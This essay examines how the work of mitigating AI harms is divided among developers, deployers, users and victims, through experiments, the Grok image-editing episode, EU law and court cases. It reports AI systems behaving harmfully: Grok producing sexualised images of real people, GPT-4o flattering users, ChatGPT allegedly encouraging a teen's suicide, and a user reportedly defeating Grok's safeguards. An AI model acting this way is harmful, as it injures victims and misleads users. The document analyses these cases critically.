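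In the basic story, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI chooses to steal it. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, where the user ordered the hacking, the user's rating was 87 and the AI's was 47.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had discovered in tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped safety tests. Participants treated the developer as a major cause in both versions. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user, significantly in the second version and less in the first, while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same.

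These results weaken the third premise. People don't automatically blame the nearest human when they know what the developer did. The second version is especially relevant because its user had failed to supervise the AI, which is the closest the experiments come to failed mitigation work.

However, the stories made clear what the developer had done wrong, whereas after a real incident the public may know only who approved the output. None of the stories included a moderator, a nurse or a victim, and the experiment collected online ratings rather than decisions by courts or employers.

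Another result partly supports the premise. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94, compared with about 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. People may judge a human who takes the final step more harshly than a machine, though choosing to hack banks is very different from missing an error.

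In a fifth experiment, the user's blame fell from about 50 to 28 when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The experiment included no developer, so it is unknown whether a company could reduce its own blame by describing its product as a collection of parts.

The third premise has better support in contracts and court decisions than in public opinion. Developers' contracts make users responsible for checking answers, and courts have penalised lawyers who filed invented citations.

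### Grok's image editor, December 2025 to January 2026

The Grok episode is a useful test because the harm was large and public, and because Grok's developer, xAI, also controlled the platform, X, which it had bought in March 2025. xAI also had some warning, since 404 Media reported in May 2025 that users were publicly asking Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs, and that Grok was replying with pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis.

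In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the platform with Grok. Many users had Grok undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, either by using the button or by asking in a reply to the photograph. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, where the women and their followers could see them.

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images over 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued in 2023. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. About 23,000 of the estimated 3 million appeared to show children. The total includes sexualised images of all kinds, so it is not a count of victims.

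| Date in January 2026 | What the company did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | Warned users that they would face consequences for illegal images | India had demanded action from X, and French ministers had contacted prosecutors |
| 9 | Limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers | The British regulator Ofcom had contacted X urgently, and the prime minister had threatened action |
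| 14 | Said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California had opened investigations |

First Musk and then X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Someone who asks for a fake nude of a colleague deserves blame, but the warning treated Grok as a neutral tool when the company could have made it refuse. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants blamed a user who ordered the harm more than they blamed the developer, but they did not rate the user as significantly more of a cause than a developer that had known about the risk.

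The restriction to subscribers meant fewer people could make these images through public replies. X later defended it as a way to hold abusers accountable, since paying customers are easier to identify. That may deter some people, but abusers can be identified only after they have made an image. Free users could still edit pictures elsewhere on X and in Grok's separate app. The British prime minister's office objected that X had made creating unlawful images "a premium service".

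The restrictions of January 14 went much further. X blocked the edits for everyone on Grok's public account and said it would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where this was illegal. Far fewer of the images then appeared in public, but private requests often still worked. Soon after the announcement, Reuters journalists asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts. In a second round in late January, it did so in 29 of 43.

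X did not explain why it acted when it did, so the order of events can't prove what forced each change. But women had been complaining since the first days, and the strongest restrictions came only after two countries had blocked Grok and regulators had opened investigations. Lawsuits against xAI also followed. This supports the second premise, because the company did more as the consequences of inaction grew. The difference between public replies and private requests also fits that premise, since outsiders could easily see the replies.

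The episode gives less support to the rest of the argument. It was clearly evasion rather than a true responsibility gap, because xAI knew what Grok was doing and could have stopped it. But the victims' reports did not hide the harm from the company, as the first premise requires, and governments continued to hold X and xAI responsible despite the attempt to blame users. The argument may better describe less visible cases, such as when someone makes a fake nude in a private app and sends it to one classmate. In those cases the victim may do all the work of responding, and no government hears about it.

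### When complaints lead to a correction

Complaints had a much quicker effect on ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25. Users soon posted examples of the model's sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, including praise for someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's account of the mistake, published that May, shows that user feedback had also helped cause it. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because test scores and early users' ratings were good. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release checks, and it promised to add one and to let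 concerns about behaviour block future releases.

Ratings and complaints are both unpaid feedback, but they contain different information. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, and people often like flattery. A complaint with a copy of the conversation lets an engineer see what went wrong.

OpenAI also had an easier problem than xAI. It could fix the fault by restoring the previous version of the model. Anyone with an account could reproduce the fault, and the people complaining were OpenAI's own customers. Many of the women whose photographs Grok altered had never prompted it, and xAI would have had to restrict a popular new feature to help them.

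Customers' complaints can change a product without making it safer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, and some users reacted as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored the older model, then retired it permanently in February 2026. People may have good reasons to want a familiar model, but the volume of protest doesn't measure how much harm a product does.

Researchers have used posts about this loss to test a faster way of detecting harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, using a Gemini model to find about 575,000 posts about AI harms and sort them into 12 categories. Posts about grief for a discontinued AI companion rose sharply in August 2025 and February 2026, and the increases were visible within days.

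This method uses what people have already written, so they don't have to find the right reporting form. It can also pick up harm to people who don't use the product, which a developer's logs usually miss. Some posts came from people who said they had become targets after a popular AI tool let users undress people in photographs. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, so the method may overlook many other victims.

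The results also need a lot of sorting. About 45% of the posts expressed general frustration with a product, often alongside another complaint. When the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had labelled as AI harm, about 30% did not qualify. Rowe and colleagues leave it to future work to design a tool for passing the findings to product teams. They have shown that complaints can reveal a problem early, but not that a developer will then fix it.

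Reports are more likely to lead to a correction if they reach someone who can change the system, contain enough detail to reproduce the fault, and are combined with similar reports. The developer must also have something to lose by ignoring them. In the invented example, a developer that would have to pay for all the harm but sees only 30% of it would make the fix once reports raised that share above 40%. If the developer doesn't have to pay, better reports may change nothing.

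The number of repeat reports can help show whether a correction has worked. If victims keep reporting the same fault at the same rate for months, their work is probably a substitute for a fix. A fall in reports is harder to interpret, because people may have given up on reporting. Somebody therefore has to retest the system, as the Reuters journalists did with Grok, and the test is more convincing if the developer doesn't run it.

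## How law divides the duty among developers, deployers and users

Journalists who retest Grok can show that it still undresses people in images, but they can't make its developer fix it. Lawmakers and courts can, and they have three main tools. They can impose duties before any harm occurs, such as testing or monitoring a system, and fine companies that neglect them. They can make someone pay for harm after it occurs, which is called liability. They can also decide who must prove what. This matters because a patient who must show how a vendor's secret model went wrong will often lose, even when the vendor was at fault.

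A legal duty to monitor an AI system puts the work on a company, whereas a person who has only a right to sue after being injured must discover the harm, connect it to an AI system, find a lawyer and wait for a judgment.

### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. Most of these concern "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and AI in medical devices. The Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers any company that has a system built and sells it under its own name. An app maker that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is therefore the tool's provider, and an employer that uses the tool is its deployer.

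| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Monitoring (Articles 72 and 26) | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Watch the system in use, and suspend it if it presents a risk |
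| Serious incidents (Articles 73 and 26) | Investigate, correct the fault and report to the authorities | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers also have to keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and employers have to tell workers before using such a system on them.

Under *Article 14* of the Act, as reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider can therefore meet part of its own oversight duty by writing instructions for the deployer.

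Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the provider has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, even though the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They expect this duty to be hard to enforce, because someone would have to know what the right decision was to prove that a nurse relied too much on an alarm. They want technical standards to reflect current research on the bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

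In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer et al. (2023) doubt that human oversight can do what the Act expects. People can't review every output of a large system, rare failures may not turn up in a sample, and a reviewer may notice a fault too late to prevent harm. The work can also distress the reviewer, as it does many paid moderators.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives a normal limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident, 10 days if someone died, and two days for the most widespread cases. The time runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that fails to notice one isn't late. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have reported the false tip in Philadelphia on time despite taking 72 days to find it, and only the duty to monitor could have shortened that delay.

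Incident reporting can reveal faults that no single deployer would recognise. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a 2026 amendment also requires the original provider of an AI system to share its documentation, the system's known failure modes and access for testing with any company that turns the system into a high-risk one. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may make such a change.

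### What applies now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives a deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

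Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone them. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. Until then, providers apparently have nothing to monitor or report under these articles.

Some systems will remain exempt from the new rules even after the deadlines. A company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from reworking existing products, but it also gives a vendor a reason to leave an old design unchanged when a hospital needs a better one.

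Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if it markets one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must anticipate misuse and correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

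The ban moves a good deal of work to developers, because simply forbidding these images in the terms of use is unlikely to count as a reasonable safeguard. However, the regulation's preamble excludes partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so many of the bikini pictures Grok made in January would fall outside the ban. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be committing a crime under national law but isn't breaching the Act. Victims must also rely on other laws for compensation.

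### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's main new law on compensation is the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software, which the 1985 law it replaces did not mention. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

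Suppose a vendor starts selling a sepsis alarm in 2027, and it fails to flag a patient who then loses a kidney. The patient must first present enough evidence to make a claim against the vendor plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets.

The court presumes that the alarm was defective if the vendor withholds this evidence, or if the patient shows that the alarm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect. If the technology is so complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these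 presumptions.

These rules help with facts that only the vendor knows, but the patient still has to discover that software was involved. If software fails to raise an alarm, the failure is easy to overlook because nothing happens. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people about AI-assisted decisions, but only for the sensitive uses it lists, which exclude most medical devices. Until the Act's postponed high-risk duties apply, a claimant can't use a breach of them to establish a defect and has to find a breach of some other safety law.

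Adapting a product locally can also shift liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can count as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own patients' data may therefore take on some of the vendor's legal risk as well as the vendor's work.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover privacy loss or discrimination in themselves. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude could claim for a resulting illness, but not for the humiliation alone.

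A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims that depend on fault. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, it would have let them obtain evidence about a high-risk system and let courts presume a link between the provider's fault and the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims now depend mostly on each country's rules of proof.

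### Whether a disclaimer protects the company

Chatbot companies tell users to check the output, but it is unclear how far this protects them in court. Two early decisions reached different results.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. A page on the airline's website said they couldn't apply after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on that page.

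The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. The decision put the duty to verify on the deployer and did not address the chatbot's developer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and a customer without one might have struggled to prove the claim.

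In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court ruled for the developer. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had a copy of the real lawsuit, soon established that the claim was false, and didn't publish it. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any damage, so OpenAI would probably have won without its disclaimer. The case is therefore weak evidence that a disclaimer is enough to protect a developer from liability.

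The different results make more sense given that Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while Riehl didn't believe it and nobody lost anything. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and neither settles what happens when a reader believes a false accusation. The accused person may never have seen the disclaimer or agreed to any terms.

### Misuse as a defence

Developers also argue that users cause harm by breaking the rules. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but didn't stop the conversations. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It said that its terms barred minors from using the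 product without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a user's fault can still reduce what the maker pays. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm may therefore weaken OpenAI's defence as well as support it, because the company evidently foresaw the problem when it wrote the rule. The adequacy of its safeguards then becomes more important.

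xAI has taken the misuse argument further by suing a user. On July 14, 2026, it filed a case in Texas against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that Harwood designed prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this is believed to be the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI relies on an indemnity clause in its terms, which it says obliges Harwood to cover the cost of lawsuits that his victims bring against the company.

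xAI's complaint says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. If those figures are right, the company was doing a large amount of mitigation work. But in a separate lawsuit, victims allege that one report about a girl in Wyoming included only her original photograph and none of the thousands of images that Grok had made from it. They also allege that xAI didn't respond when police asked for the rest. In that case, the police would have had to investigate without evidence that xAI could have given them.

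Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing over Grok's design. Users had made sexualised images of Asato, including a video that depicted preparations for an assault. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) describes the defence, dated October 29, by xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that reasonable viewers would see the rest as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so those images can't breach Asato's privacy. It also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

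Asato replies that the company built the model, added graphic details to users' requests and published the results from its own account. The claim seeks a High Court order for "effective and permanent technical measures" against such images. The company opposes the order, and the court has not yet ruled. The company's privacy argument resembles the one that helped OpenAI against Walters, since both depend on whether people believe the output. It is less convincing for sexual images, which can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake.

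On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies failed to prevent the images while promoting Grok and X as safe (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). Oregon makes similar allegations and adds that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). X's safety team replied that the services prohibit such images, that users deliberately got around the safeguards, and that the company has since strengthened them. Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

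A state's lawsuit spares victims the cost of bringing their own, but it may not compensate them. Virginia is seeking restitution for consumers, and a woman who has never had an X account may not qualify as one. The maximum penalty per wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Lawsuits over broken promises could also lead companies to promise less without making their products safer. Oregon's additional claim avoids that problem because it concerns the safeguards themselves.

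### Liability that developers can't pass down

In all these disputes, the company says someone else is responsible. Kretschmer and colleagues propose a fixed division of responsibility based on how a company supplies the system and where the problem comes from.

| Source of the problem | System supplied once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside changes or gaps in the data | Developer | Developer |
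| People's behaviour, such as attempts to trick the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

One proposal uses the example of a camera system that reads licence plates at a car park. If the country changes its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. The proposal would hold both the developer and deployer of a chatbot liable if they fail to guard against manipulation, because a chatbot changes more often and can learn from what its users do.

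For continuously updated systems, Kretschmer and colleagues would replace the AI Act's high-risk scheme with a joint duty to correct unlawful output quickly. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass this duty to deployers or users, because the company that deals with the user may be unable to repair the model. Under such a rule, OpenAI and Snapchat would both have been responsible for correcting an unlawful answer from Snapchat's My AI. The new Product Liability Directive already adopts part of this idea by barring manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person.

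Kretschmer and colleagues concede that a heavy burden on developers favours large firms and could slow new uses of the technology. A $2 million judgment would hardly affect Google but could close a company with ten employees. For open models, they would hold the deployer who adapts the model liable first. This protects people who publish models but could expose small creators to liability even if they have never seen the original training data.

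Liability can also make developers refuse too many requests. Suppose a developer earns one cent from each medical answer, and one answer in a million leads to a $50,000 judgment. Each answer then costs five cents in expected liability, so the developer is better off refusing all medical questions, even if the average answer is worth a dollar to the user. A developer that is liable only for inadequate safeguards has less reason to refuse, because it can take the required precautions and keep answering.

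The hardest cases involve users who intend harm. Suppose such a user and a developer cause $1 million of harm, and a court finds the user 90% responsible and the developer 10%. If each owes only its own share and the user has no money, the victim receives $100,000. Under full joint liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which then has to seek $900,000 from the user.

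That is a lot for a developer that was 10% responsible to pay, but otherwise the victim, who was not responsible at all, bears the loss. Under a rule based on fault, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. This arrangement would also allow lawsuits like xAI's against Harwood, as long as the developer compensated the victims first.

American law may move in this direction. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The false murder tip seems to fit this provision, because nobody asked the model to mislead the police. A fake nude that a user requested fits less well, since the model did what the user intended. The draft has one Republican backer, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take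 effect for 18 months.

### The work that remains

Better rules of evidence help only people who sue. Suppose a faulty program causes €20,000 of harm to each of 100 people. Twenty discover that the program was responsible, five of them sue, and two can prove their case. The developer pays €40,000 for €2 million of harm, or 2%. If better rules let four of the five win, it pays €80,000, or 4%. The other 96 still bear their own losses, 80 of them because they never learned that the program was responsible.

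Monitoring could identify the people harmed, but Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report incidents to the authorities, not to those people. The European ban on systems that make fake nudes goes further because it aims to prevent the images, which would leave victims with nothing to find or report. If a system makes one anyway, the victim still has to find it and demand its removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States sets a deadline for platforms to remove reported images but leaves the search to the victim.

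The rules on human oversight mostly give formal titles to people who already do the work. A nurse who responds to a sepsis alarm may become its official overseer, with a right to training and the authority to override it. These are improvements, but the nurse will have the same number of patients unless the hospital adds staff. The title may also make it easier to blame the nurse when the alarm fails.

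## What would make the division of the work fair

The law can make a nurse the official overseer of a sepsis alarm, but it takes a moral argument to show that the nurse should do that work instead of the vendor. Philosophers and economists have proposed several principles for dividing such burdens, mostly while writing about climate change, poverty and accidents.

### Who caused it, who profits and who can help

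Under the contribution principle, whoever creates a risk should deal with the results. *Global Justice and Climate Change* (Miller, 2008) discusses the best-known version, "polluter pays", which requires a company that poisons a river to clean it up or compensate the people it harmed. The rule discourages pollution and holds people responsible for their effect on the world, good or bad. By the same reasoning, xAI should bear the cost of removing the images that people made with Grok's edit button.

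The polluter-pays principle is little help when the polluter is dead or can't be found. Miller points out that most of the people who emitted greenhouse gases more than a generation ago are dead, so their descendants would have to pay. A hobbyist who published, under a false name, a model for undressing people in photos may be just as hard to reach, and the victims still need help. Miller also warns against accepting a principle because it gives the answer one was hoping for, which is tempting when the obvious party to charge is a rich technology company.

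Under the benefit principle, those who profit from a system should bear the burden of reducing its harms. Reddit earns money from forums that volunteers keep usable, so it seems fair to ask Reddit for something in return. But profit is a poor measure of what someone owes. A person who gives away a model that makes fake nudes of real people earns nothing but owes the victims a great deal. A patient whose cancer an AI system detects may gain more than the vendor does, but isn't obliged to pay for the data workers' therapy.

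The capacity principle gives the work to whoever is best able to do it, so the strongest swimmer on a beach should save a drowning child. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a philosophy blog post, quotes Miller's objection that this combines a rescuer's effectiveness with the burden of the rescue on them. The strongest swimmer may also be terrified of the water. The post replies that fear matters to capacity only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed. On this view, two people who can save the child equally well have an equally strong duty, even if one of them would ruin a set of work clothes.

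That reply works for a single rescue that places only a small burden on the rescuer, but moderation can last for years. A moderator who speaks the language of a war zone may judge its videos most accurately and also be the most likely to recognise the dead. Miller's view fits this case better because it takes the distress into account even when the moderator's decisions stay accurate. Capacity also can't settle who should pay. Google could probably afford to repair the harm done by a small rival's chatbot, but few people would think it fair to make Google pay for it.

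### Least cost and choice

The economic approach places the burden on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Courts sometimes use a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. A user deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer makes the same comparison. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts instead decide which party was best placed to make the comparison and act on it. That party, the least-cost avoider, then pays for the accident. The court doesn't need to know the right precaution, because the party that pays has a reason to find it. When a chatbot gives a wrong voting deadline, the least-cost avoider is usually the developer, since one fix can replace thousands of checks by users.

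Sometimes both parties should take care. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) point out in *Sharing Residual Liability* that the law has traditionally put all the remaining loss on one side, and argue that sharing it can work better. Suppose a chatbot's errors would cost each user €100 a year if nobody took care. Testing costs the developer €10 per user and halves the loss. Checking costs the user €10 and halves the loss that is left.

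| Who bears the remaining loss | Who takes care | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer only | €60 |
| The user | The user only | €60 |
| Half each | Both | €45 |

Users gain nothing by checking if the developer compensates them in full, and the developer gains nothing by testing if users bear the whole loss. If they split the loss equally, each side gains by taking care, which costs it €10 but reduces the total loss by at least €25 and so saves that side at least €12.50.

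The least-cost approach is least fair when it assigns the work to victims. The least-cost way to prevent fake nudes might be for women to delete every public photograph of themselves. Counting their withdrawal from public life as a large cost might change that result, but the demand would be unfair even if it didn't. Simons (2016), in *Victim Fault and Victim Strict Responsibility in Anglo-American Tort Law*, argues that the law should not usually hold victims and injurers to symmetrical standards of care. One reason to agree is that a careless developer endangers other people, while a careless victim mostly endangers herself.

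Another approach starts from what people chose. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon 1986) examines why it matters morally that an outcome resulted from someone's choice. *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (Voorhoeve) adapts one of Scanlon's examples, in which officials have to move hazardous material to a safe place. They fence off the route and warn everyone, but one resident climbs the fence out of curiosity and falls ill. On Scanlon's view, the resident has little ground for complaint because the officials gave everyone a good enough chance to stay safe. It doesn't follow that the resident deserved to fall ill, or that the officials could have given the warning without building the fence.

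By this reasoning, a disclaimer under a chatbot is a warning that counts for little unless the company has also built in protections against the harm. The conditions in which people choose matter too. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* describes someone with a deadline who clicks "Agree" on software terms without reading them. That person made a choice, but the conditions gave it little value as protection.

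Voorhoeve thinks Scanlon measures the value of opportunities in the wrong way, and would also consider how well placed people are to reach good outcomes and avoid bad ones, given how they tend to choose. This makes disclaimers look even weaker because, as Lange notes, people forget a company's warning about a chatbot's flattery or assume that the current conversation is an exception. Voorhoeve also gives priority to preventing harms that people can't avoid by choosing well, such as the harm to a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered. She made no relevant choice, so the principle can't justify giving her the work, but it also doesn't identify who should do it.

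### Combining the principles

Miller's own answer combines several principles. *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) asks who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right, which Miller calls remedial responsibility. According to a review from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Miller's later book lists several links to the victim that can create this responsibility: moral responsibility, causal responsibility, benefit, capacity and membership of the same community. When different parties have different links, people have to judge which are strongest.

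Under this account, somebody nearly always has to act, which is its main advantage. Miller, quoted by Brooks, considers it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. If the maker of a fake nude has vanished, the platform that hosts it still has a link to the victim. But Miller's list is better at identifying someone to help than at deciding who should bear the burden, because a party with a strong link may step in while the party at fault does nothing. Brooks makes this objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* about states that cause suffering abroad. A hospital that quietly corrects its vendor's mistakes would be a similar case.

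Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) discusses harms that no single party caused. Its main example is the clothing industry, where a retailer may buy through an importer, an exporter and a contractor from factories whose owners say competition leaves them no choice about wages. Young calls this a structural injustice, meaning that many people following accepted rules together put others at risk of deprivation or domination. Everyone who takes part shares responsibility for changing the process, even if nobody can trace the harm to a particular purchase, and those with more power over the process have more responsibility. This responsibility is more about future reform than blame for the past, and people can meet it only by acting together.

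Young's model fits the low pay of data workers across a whole industry, where a developer that paid more might lose business to others. It fits Grok's edit button badly, because one company made an identifiable decision. Young would agree, since the model is meant to supplement ordinary liability for wrongdoing, not replace it. Young also admits that the 2005 paper doesn't settle how much each participant owes. A company could exploit that by agreeing that everyone is responsible and then doing very little.

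### When the injured have to teach

Young thinks victims share responsibility for reform, partly because they know things that others don't. *Epistemic Exploitation* (Berenstain, 2016) describes how such knowledge can become a burden. Epistemic exploitation occurs when privileged people compel marginalised people to explain the oppression they face. The work is unpaid, emotionally draining and often unrecognised, and it takes time from other things. Refusing is also risky. In one of Berenstain's examples, a stranger touches a Black woman's hair, and when she objects, a companion asks why she was rude. She may look hostile if she declines to explain. Explaining is tiring, and she has to explain more if the companion doubts her.

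Activists can face a similar bind when a platform asks them to explain why a phrase that its filter allowed is a threat. If they refuse, the threat may stay up, but if they agree, a reviewer may tell them that the phrase looks harmless. Jess Asato faces something similar in her lawsuit, where the company's defence that viewers would see Grok's pictures as fictitious leaves her to show why a fake can still injure someone. Not every report requires this kind of explanation. A form that asks only for a link and a signature is still a burden, but it doesn't make the victim defend her view of what happened.

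One objection is that outsiders can't fix what they don't understand, and often only the people affected can explain it. *Epistemic Entrapment* (Neal 2018) accepts that Berenstain has identified norms of inquiry that people should avoid, but argues that the account creates more barriers. Berenstain does allow for teaching that people freely choose, but a paid invitation can still be coercive. An essay on Philosophie InDebate describes institutions that ask trans groups to help with projects that will affect them and will go ahead whether or not they take part. A fee doesn't make the choice much freer if refusing means that the project goes ahead with nobody to object.

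A developer can avoid imposing much of this burden by using what people have already written. Berenstain points out that the needed concepts often exist but the privileged have not taken them up. A company that wants to filter ethnic insults could start with published research and hire speakers of the language, then ask activists about the remaining cases. The activists should be able to decline without becoming less safe.

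### The case for giving developers the work

The argument that developers should carry the work runs as follows:

1. The party that controls a risk, knows most about it and profits from it should do the work of mitigating it.
2. Developers control their systems, know most about them and profit from them.
3. So developers should do most of the mitigation work.

Maitra and colleagues add a political reason. They argue that public attention is limited, so debate that concentrates on individual behaviour tends to neglect regulation, as research on climate debates has found. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on the computing cost of polite messages, people urged users to be less polite, and researchers calculated the energy cost of saying thank you. Meanwhile, the companies continued to make the decisions about data centres and model size.

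Lange argues that developers have a fiduciary duty that doesn't depend on political effects. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has to put another person's interests first. The duty requires both control over someone's interests and an undertaking to act for that person, on which they reasonably rely. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have it and are not usually fiduciaries. Lange argues that developers give this undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive and invites people to confide in it over months. On this view, small print can't cancel the undertaking, because the product renews it in every conversation.

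The second premise is often only partly true. A developer doesn't know how many alarms a ward's nurses can handle, and it loses control of a model once people have downloaded the weights. Lange leaves downloaded models out of the argument and says that where the developer and deployer are different companies, the duties fall on whoever has the relevant control. That is a sensible reply, but it means the argument no longer assigns the duties to developers unless they control the fault.

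The fiduciary argument also applies only to people who rely on the system. If a stranger uses an image generator to make a fake nude image of a woman, she has no relationship with the generator's developer, so her claim has to rest on the contribution principle or on the ordinary duty not to harm others.

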